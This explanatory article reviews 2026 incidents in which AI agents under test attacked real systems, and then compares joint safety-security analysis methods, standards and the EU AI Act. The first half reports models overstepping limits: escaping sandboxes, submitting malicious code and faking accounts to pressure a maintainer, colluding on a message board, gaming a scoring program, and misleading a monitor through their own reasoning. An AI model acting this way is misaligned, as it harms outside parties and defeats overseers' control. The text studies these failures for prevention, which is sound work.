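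A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two faults in the models. The full assessment in September called these faults biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence to justify continuing, and recklessness, which means being willing to continue the task even when this could do harm. Anthropic also conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed from what they said they believed.

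In July, Opus 4.7 looked worst because it alone had kept attacking after recognising that its target was real, but in September Anthropic was most worried about Mythos 5. The transcripts of these two cases were unchanged, and the new conclusions came mainly from experiments on them. A faulty model is a bigger problem for Anthropic than a faulty test, so the revision is somewhat more credible for going against the company's commercial interest.

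### What happened when researchers changed the evidence

A false belief that the internet was simulated does not seem to have caused the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic's researchers re-ran the model from the point where it was about to commit to publishing the package, with added evidence that the internet was real. The share of re-runs in which the model said that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took actions outside the test environment in about 45% of re-runs, much the same as before.

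The model refrained from uploading the package by its original route only when it was told outright that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of re-runs.

Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that it had reached real systems. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the incident in isolation, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly said that the systems were real for about 1% of its actions. Part of this gap arises because the researchers asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself. This can't explain the whole gap, because the original model did address the question for 72% of its actions, when it described the output as simulated.

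Opus 4.7 generally accepted that its target was real but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. A record showing that the company had existed for years barely changed how often the model interacted with the company's system, which it did in 67% of re-runs with the record and 69% without it. A notice that access was not permitted lowered the rate to 23%, and most of those re-runs involved only reading data. A forceful instruction from the operator lowered the rate to zero.

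After the same misconfiguration, Mythos 5 continued despite signs that the internet was real, while Opus 4.7 continued on the assumption that it had permission. In the terms used for the drone, the two failures therefore shared a trigger but probably not a mechanism. A clearer warning that the target was real would have done little to stop Opus 4.7.

### The model that stopped

The internal research model was the only one that stopped after recognising a real target, and this had been one of Anthropic's reasons for optimism in July. When the researchers restarted it from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of re-runs.

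It might still have stopped later. If every ten actions gave it a fresh 5.5% chance, the probability of stopping within 100 actions would be

1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%

If the model instead tended to make the same decision each time, the probability would stay much closer to 5.5%. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is more accurate. Either way, one good decision in one transcript was weak evidence that the model would reliably stop.

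Telling the model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed worked much better. In another experiment with this instruction, it gave up in every re-run within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its incident, but the command didn't work because Anthropic's own software was misconfigured. This second fault in the test setup, unrelated to the internet connection, helped to keep that run going.

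Instructions also lost their effect quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of re-runs when a reminder to stay within the named targets was the last thing in its context, and in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

### Evidence from inside the models

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5 privately doubted its own claims that its environment was simulated. One tool turns a model's internal numbers into a written description. At 44 of the 234 actions in the transcript where the model called its environment simulated (19%), the description indicated that the environment was real. Using a second tool, Anthropic found that words of uncertainty, such as "perhaps", were active internally at 11.6% of text positions when the model called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in matched passages.

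Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence because the first tool can produce false descriptions and the second gives only single words. The 19% figure would be more informative if compared with the rate at which the tool produces such descriptions when an environment really is simulated. The changed-evidence experiments provide stronger evidence because they measured what the model did. They support the charge of recklessness better than any claim that the model knew the truth and hid it.

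### When the internet was open on purpose

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst of these, it submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

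The four Anthropic incidents could not have happened without the internet connection, because a sealed environment would have contained no real systems to attack. But this kind of failure can occur without a misconfiguration, since Mythos 5 behaved similarly when the access was deliberate. Access alone was also not enough to cause the failure, because the same model stayed within bounds in 34 of its 43 runs. The misconfiguration explains how Anthropic's models reached the internet, but not why they attacked the systems they found there.

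AISI's test is an imperfect control for Anthropic's, however. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that the task couldn't be solved within the intended scope. This doesn't explain every case, because in other runs the agent exceeded that scope despite having the instructions it needed. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to attack or deceive outsiders, because it assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need to be told.

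The figure of nine in 43 is also uncertain. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. But one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Some of the nine runs may therefore have gone wrong because an earlier one had. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in one of 35 runs, which suggests a real difference between the models, but the possible dependence between runs makes the size of that difference hard to estimate.

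In follow-up simulations, Järviniemi and colleagues inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary that Mythos 5 used to track its work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. The model continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section with an instruction not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding that one unambiguous line was enough to stop the upload. The results may differ because of where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the output the model had just received, whereas the edited summary described earlier work, and the model then had up to 50 turns to continue. That would fit the finding that the effect of a reminder fades after a few turns, although the two experiments also used different exercises.

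Mythos 5 was not the only model to behave this way. In one of these experiments, six of the seven models frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

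### OpenAI, Meta and Google

In the OpenAI incident, the models had to break out of their test environment, whereas the agents in the other two incidents used a connection that was already open. The OpenAI models escaped through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Willison (2026) says they were trying to get the solutions to the test they were taking.

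METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent six unpaid days investigating at OpenAI and published its findings on 26 August. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 took part in the attack. METR concluded that the agents were trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. This motive differs slightly from stealing the answers, but either would help an agent score well without doing the task.

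METR also found that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, which is a problem for any diagnosis that relies on transcripts alone. In September, Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to also investigate its four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. AISI is sharing its own transcripts with METR, which should allow one outside group to compare all three cases.

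CNN reported in August that a model from Meta had also hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google both confirmed that their models had entered real systems. With five organisations affected, one contractor's mistake no longer plausibly explains all the incidents.

### One cause or several?

In these cases, the system under test was itself the intruder, so "security" here refers to the boundary that should have kept it in.

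| Case | Reliability: the test setup | Security: the boundary | Safety: the models' conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Wrong statement about internet access; some targets unreachable | Open by mistake | Attacked outside companies |
| UK AISI | Some prompts made the task look impossible | Open on purpose | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive its maintainer |
| OpenAI | Agents meant to work alone could exchange messages | Sealed, but with an unknown vulnerability | Broke out and attacked Hugging Face |

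Some commentators attribute the incidents to poor containment alone. *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* (Paganini, 2026) traces all four Anthropic incidents to the misconfiguration. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called the OpenAI incident more of a containment story than an attacker story and drew the same lessons from Anthropic's incidents. Effective containment would have prevented the real intrusions whatever the models tried to do, so this view is a good guide to what engineers should fix first. It explains the incidents less well, because containment would not have changed the models' conduct, and OpenAI's agents show that a model willing to attack can find a hole in a boundary its developers thought was closed.

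The other reading is that several faults had to coincide, as under the AND gate of a fault tree:

intrusion = internet reachable AND model leaves its task AND model attacks what it finds AND nobody stops it

The experiments support this structure, because changing a single condition often prevented the attack. Giving one model a permitted way to give up was enough, while another model needed to be clearly refused permission. Anthropic also found that the cyberattack filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

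But the faults weren't independent. A task that can't be completed is a reliability failure of the test, and it also gives a model a reason to look outside the test environment. Three of the four Anthropic incidents began after the model had lost its target or failed to find the flag. The same biased reasoning could defeat a safeguard. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the monitor, as if they were independent, would have badly underestimated the risk.

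Anthropic suspects that models learn this conduct partly from faulty training tasks, which they can complete only by cheating or can easily cheat on. To test this, it trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 sets of such tasks. In a simplified simulation of the OpenAI incident, this version attacked Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models did. If Anthropic is right, tasks with no honest solution can both teach models this behaviour in training and trigger it in tests.

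Anthropic had also excluded some tasks that reward a model for accepting failure from Mythos 5's training, because it worried that they made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, but Anthropic now considers the exclusion a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5. This looks like a conflict between usefulness and safety, although Anthropic now doubts that the tasks caused much of the laziness.

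Based on these experiments, training is the best candidate for a shared cause, but the evidence is incomplete. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, and milder forms of it did not become more common as training went on. So far, it appears that several faults occurred together, and some made others more likely or harder to catch.

The fixes also fit this reading better than they fit a single cause. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and changes to test design. Anthropic now asks outside testers to check that a task can be solved. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), which still apply if someone has left the connection open, instead of as claims ("You do not have internet access").

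### How far a few incidents can be generalised

Investigators chose these transcripts because something had gone wrong in them. To learn how much an open connection or an impossible task adds to the risk, they would also need to count the runs that ended harmlessly under the same conditions. In an initial scan of its own tests, METR (2026) found no evidence that agents had hacked outsiders, but that could reflect better containment, easier tasks, different models or luck.

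Simulations can supply the missing comparisons between models. In 150 simulated runs based on the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had said, correctly this time, that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake. The automated program running the simulations also tried to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages don't predict how often these models would do harm in a real system.

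Newer models do not always behave better. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that this OpenAI model attacked outsiders more often than two of its predecessors.

Anthropic believes that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. In its own simulations of ordinary software work, however, Mythos 5 tried to get past the boundary of its test environment in 59% of runs. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 the model most likely to do this, but its chart shows a rate of 70% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. Mythos 5.1 never tried. Attempts to cross a boundary are therefore not limited to hacking exercises or to the model behind the worst incidents.

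## Whether engineers find more when they analyse the properties together

The investigators of the 2026 test incidents looked at reliability, security and safety together because all three had already failed. Engineers designing a new car, boat or drone have to decide before anything has failed whether one team will analyse all three properties or specialists will analyse each separately. Joint analysis is worth the effort if it finds hazards that separate specialists miss, or finds hazards earlier, while they are still cheap to fix.

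Researchers have compared joint methods with each other on the same system, but in the comparisons described below, they did not also have separate safety and security teams analyse the system as a control to see what those teams would miss.

### Three ways to divide the work

Supporters of full unification want one process that produces one list of hazards. Lee and Madnick (2021), in *Cybersafety Approach to Cybersecurity Analysis and Mitigation for Mobility-as-a-Service*, argue that analysing safety and security separately misses hazards that arise between components, or between engineers, managers and regulators. Separate teams may also discover conflicts between their requirements late in a project, when changing the design costs more.

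A unified approach might also hide the conflicts it is meant to resolve, according to a 1999 warning cited in *Empirical studies of methods for safety and security co-analysis of autonomous boat* (Torkildson, Li and colleagues, 2018). For example, a team that writes the single requirement "the door must protect people from fire and burglars" may not notice that the two aims conflict.

Security-informed safety is a more limited proposal. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud set it out in a 2013 paper subtitled "If it's not secure, it's not safe". Engineers keep the safety argument but ask whether each step would still hold if someone attacked the system. Suppose the argument for a drone rests on 50,000 hours of flight without an accident. Those hours are evidence about the software the drone was running at the time. If an attacker can install different software, the flight hours no longer show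 that the drone is safe, so the argument needs another premise, such as that the drone rejects any software its manufacturer hasn't signed. This approach covers only attacks that could make the system unsafe, so it would not cover the theft of customers' addresses from the drone.

*An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) proposes a third arrangement, the Safety-Security Assurance Framework. Safety and security teams keep their own methods but exchange information at agreed points. For example, if the security team finds a vulnerability in the drone's radio, a link in the shared model marks every hazard that depends on the radio, and the safety team re-examines those hazards.

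Johnson and Kelly give several reasons for keeping safety and security teams apart. Security teams are often small, so their members can't attend every meeting that a joint method requires. Security knowledge also goes out of date quickly, and several major patches may appear during one full joint analysis. Safety engineers usually measure risk by combining severity with likelihood, while security engineers also consider an attacker's motives and find likelihood much harder to estimate. Openness can also cause conflict, because a clear public argument for a system's safety can show attackers where the system is weak.

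These reasons are plausible, but the 2019 paper is a proposal and reports no trial. *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)* (2020) notes that the framework assumes engineers build the design as a set of models, and that projects without such models need more work to set up the exchange points. Johnson and Kelly say that no unified method has been widely adopted, which they attribute to the methods being unrealistic. Another possible reason is that few customers or regulators have asked for one.

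### Three methods on one boat

Torkildson and colleagues tried three joint methods on the Revolt, a three-metre model of a planned cargo ship. The model was still remotely operated, although its developers intended to make it autonomous. The researchers did all the analyses themselves.

In the first method, FMVEA (failure mode, vulnerabilities and effects analysis), analysts list how each component could fail and how somebody could attack it. The second combines STPA with its security extension, and analysts use both to look for dangerous commands. In the third, CHASSIS (combined harm assessment of safety and security for information systems), analysts start from the ways people use a system and work out how each could go wrong by accident or through misuse.

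| Method, in the order used | Hours | Example of a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| FMVEA | 55 | The communication link fails, or somebody jams it |
| STPA and STPA-Sec | 105 | A command to change speed arrives too late because somebody is jamming the wireless link |
| CHASSIS | 82.5 | An operator skips the safety and security procedures, and delayed commands reach the boat too late |

(The hours are totals of the times given for each activity. The STPA total includes 23 hours spent on finding remedies.)

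The jamming example is the best evidence here for analysing safety and security together. FMVEA listed jamming as a threat to one component, while STPA linked it to a boat that changes speed too late. Torkildson and colleagues note that the safety and security parts of FMVEA can be done independently, so the method may miss interactions between them. FMVEA is therefore the closest thing in the study to separate analysis, but it is a poor substitute for a control group. A safety specialist working alone might have listed late commands, a security specialist might have listed jamming, and a short conversation could have connected the two.

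Torkildson and colleagues conclude that STPA and CHASSIS can help analysts find more hazards than FMVEA, but they don't report how many hazards each method found or how many the methods had in common. The analyses also covered different things, with FMVEA concentrating on the boat's main computer, STPA on four kinds of command, and CHASSIS on operating the boat remotely. The researchers already knew the boat from the first analysis when they began the other two, which could have helped them find more hazards. Knowing the boat should also have saved them time, yet the later analyses took longer, so those methods probably do require more effort.

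None of the three methods was clearly best. CHASSIS relied most on expert judgement, and according to an earlier comparison with FMVEA on a car system, a new group of experts might reach different results. STPA-Sec can miss security problems that don't make the system unsafe, such as badly encrypted files, a weakness that *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (2020) also describes. Torkildson and colleagues thought that none of the methods would be enough for a system that learns.

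### Forty-eight requirements and twenty-three

Lee and Madnick do give numbers. They analysed wireless software updates for a fleet of driverless taxis, using CHASSIS and their own method, cybersafety, which is based on STPA. These are the requirements each method produced:

| Kind of requirement | Cybersafety | CHASSIS |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 7 | 2 |
| Organisation and operations | 14 | 7 |
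| Vehicle design | 13 | 10 |
| The operator's computer systems | 14 | 4 |
| Total | 48 | 23 |

Cybersafety produced more than twice as many requirements, but only three of the 25 extra ones concerned vehicle design. Almost half concerned management and operations, which cybersafety deliberately includes and CHASSIS wasn't designed to cover. The count also depends on how finely the analyst divides the requirements. Lee and Madnick list rewards for outside hackers who report vulnerabilities and a dedicated security team as two requirements, but another analyst might have combined them as "look for vulnerabilities". Their text gives the cybersafety total as 44, not 48.

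Lee and Madnick don't report how many requirements both methods found, which would be more useful. Together, the two methods produced at most 71 different requirements, if the lists had nothing in common. The total was more than the 48 that cybersafety found, because CHASSIS alone identified some requirements, including protection against outdated updates installed through human error.

The overlap could also help to show how much both methods missed. If two independent analysts find n₁ and n₂ problems, and m of these are the same, a standard estimate of the total number of problems is

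n₁ × n₂ / m

With 20 requirements in common, the estimated total would be 48 × 23 / 20, or about 55, so the two methods would have found nearly all of them. With 10 in common, the estimate would be about 110, and the methods would have missed roughly half. But the formula is reliable only if the two sets of findings are independent, and the same researchers applied both methods. They would probably overlook some of the same requirements each time, which would make the estimate too low.

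One hazard in the analysis is that a vehicle receives an important update too late. This can happen because the file is too big, because too many vehicles are downloading at once, or because an attacker has entered the vehicle's internal network. A joint analysis puts these causes side by side, but no single fix removes both the accidental causes and the attack. Lee and Madnick give each cause its own remedy: smaller files, staggered downloads, and separate networks for safety-critical functions.

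Lee and Madnick also checked their recommendations against a real hack, in which two researchers took remote control of a Jeep Cherokee, and concluded that the recommendations would probably have reduced the risk. This is weak support for the method, because the hack had been public for years and Lee and Madnick discuss it in their introduction. Analysts who already know how an attack worked can easily recommend measures that would have stopped it.

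A fair trial of joint analysis would need several pairs of teams with equal expertise and the same total working hours. In each pair, one team would analyse the system jointly, while the safety and security specialists in the other would work separately. Judges who didn't know which team had written which list would then count the serious hazards that only the joint team found. They would also need to count those that only the separate specialists found, because a joint team may give up depth for breadth.

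Without such a trial, the small comparisons suggest only that engineers are likely to find more hazards with two methods than with one, because different methods draw attention to different hazards. This would also be true of two safety methods, so it isn't specific to joint analysis.

### What practitioners think

*Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018) reports a survey of people who work on safety-critical systems such as aircraft, cars and railways. The 95 who answered the questions about security agreed that safety depends on security, but were divided on whether security depends on safety. They also agreed that safety and security specialists rarely work together on requirements or assurance, and that this harms safety work.

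These answers fit security-informed safety, which assumes that safety depends on security, better than full unification. But the respondents were volunteers, recruited largely through online groups and mailing lists for safety specialists, and only four of all those surveyed said they knew any methods for assessing security threats. Their disagreement over whether security depends on safety is therefore weak evidence either way. Security engineers might have thought of more cases like the burglar who sets off a fire alarm to unlock a door.

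It is also unclear why the respondents believed that safety depends on security, but they probably relied more on experience, demonstrations and reasoning than on accident records. Gleirscher and Nyokabi mention an earlier review of more than 370 accident and incident reports from aviation, road vehicles and railways, which found no computer security problems. Many of those reports gave little information about subtle causes, so attacks could have gone unnoticed.

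A newer study asked seven researchers at a two-hour workshop about SAFT-GT, the toolchain for combined trees described in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*. SAFT-GT starts with a hand-drawn fault tree and automatically adds attacks based on public lists of software vulnerabilities. The researchers knew more about safety than security, and they watched presentations but didn't use the tool.

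Six of the seven participants rated the overall approach as relevant or very relevant, but only one said it was applicable, and the other six were neutral. Five were also neutral about the relevance of combining fault trees and attack trees, the step that makes the analysis joint. The paper says that the study confirms the tool's relevance and practical applicability, but the ratings hardly support the claim of applicability. However, the participants rated applicability before the presentation on combining the trees.

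The performance tests are more informative than the opinions. On a laboratory drone, the process took about 15 minutes and turned a fault tree with 9 gates into a combined tree with 814. This partly answers Johnson and Kelly's objection that joint analysis can't keep up with security patches, because a computer can repeat the work whenever the list of vulnerabilities changes. But the tool can't find attacks that nobody has recorded, and people still have to draw the original fault tree. To show that the tool could handle a very large model, the researchers included some vulnerabilities that were probably false matches, so the size of the combined tree isn't evidence of better analysis.

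In *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report on a five-day workshop in June 2024 with 30 participants, mostly specialists in mathematical verification and in robots and software agents. They argue that these communities should work together more closely, but the workshop was not meant to combine safety with security. One of their case studies is a drone that inspects mines and must fly home by itself if it loses its signal. The description covers collisions, fire and explosion, but doesn't mention deliberate jamming. A security team would probably have raised this, because a jammer could end every inspection, just as it could ground the delivery drone that lands whenever it loses its signal.

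Regulators seem to favour coordination. Representatives of six British regulatory and assurance bodies met in September 2024 to discuss inspection robots. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that they wanted an early safety case to include both a hazard analysis and a security analysis. Separate teams could do the two analyses, but someone would have to fit the results into one argument.

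Surveys and workshops like these can establish what specialists believe and where they have trouble working together. If safety engineers say they rarely meet security engineers, that is good evidence of a gap in communication. But these methods can't show how many hazards engineers overlook as a result, because respondents don't know what their own analyses missed.

### How the rules divide the work

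Three international standards divide the analysis of a road vehicle according to what causes the danger. Suppose a driverless car fails to brake for a pedestrian:

| Standard | Published | Causes it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 (second edition) | Malfunctions in electronics and software | A processor fault loses the command to brake |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Limits of a design that works as intended, and foreseeable misuse | Low sun blinds the camera |
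| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Attacks | Somebody alters the camera image |

The standards coordinate these analyses without merging them. ISO 26262 requires companies to maintain communication between safety and security engineers. ISO/SAE 21434 uses the ISO 26262 severity scale to rate injuries that an attack could cause, so the two teams can at least agree on how bad an outcome would be. Bramberger, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Co-engineering of Safety and Security Life Cycles for Engineering of Automotive Systems*, wrote that no standard then provided a structured process for engineering safety and security together. ISO/SAE 21434 came out two years later and added links between the two, but it leaves companies to work out most of the process.

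Dividing the work by cause can make a shared repair look like a bad investment. Suppose a second type of sensor costs €300 per car and would prevent €150 of expected harm from each of the three causes in the table. Each team would reject the sensor if it counted only its own benefit, although the total benefit is €450. The teams would catch this mistake in a joint analysis, but they would also catch it by comparing their lists of rejected repairs.

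Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act puts some of these concerns together. It requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure safely, to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. One paragraph covers errors and faults and suggests backups, and another covers attacks, including adversarial examples and tampering with training data. The article doesn't require joint analysis, so a company could give the two paragraphs to different teams and still comply. The Act deals with harm to people mainly through a separate article on risk management.

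The Act came into force in August 2024, and Article 15 was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars or to drones covered by EU aviation law, because both have their own approval rules. Under the Act, EU lawmakers only have to take its requirements into account when they write new approval rules for them. For a driverless car, vehicle regulations and the three ISO standards therefore still mainly determine how the work is divided.
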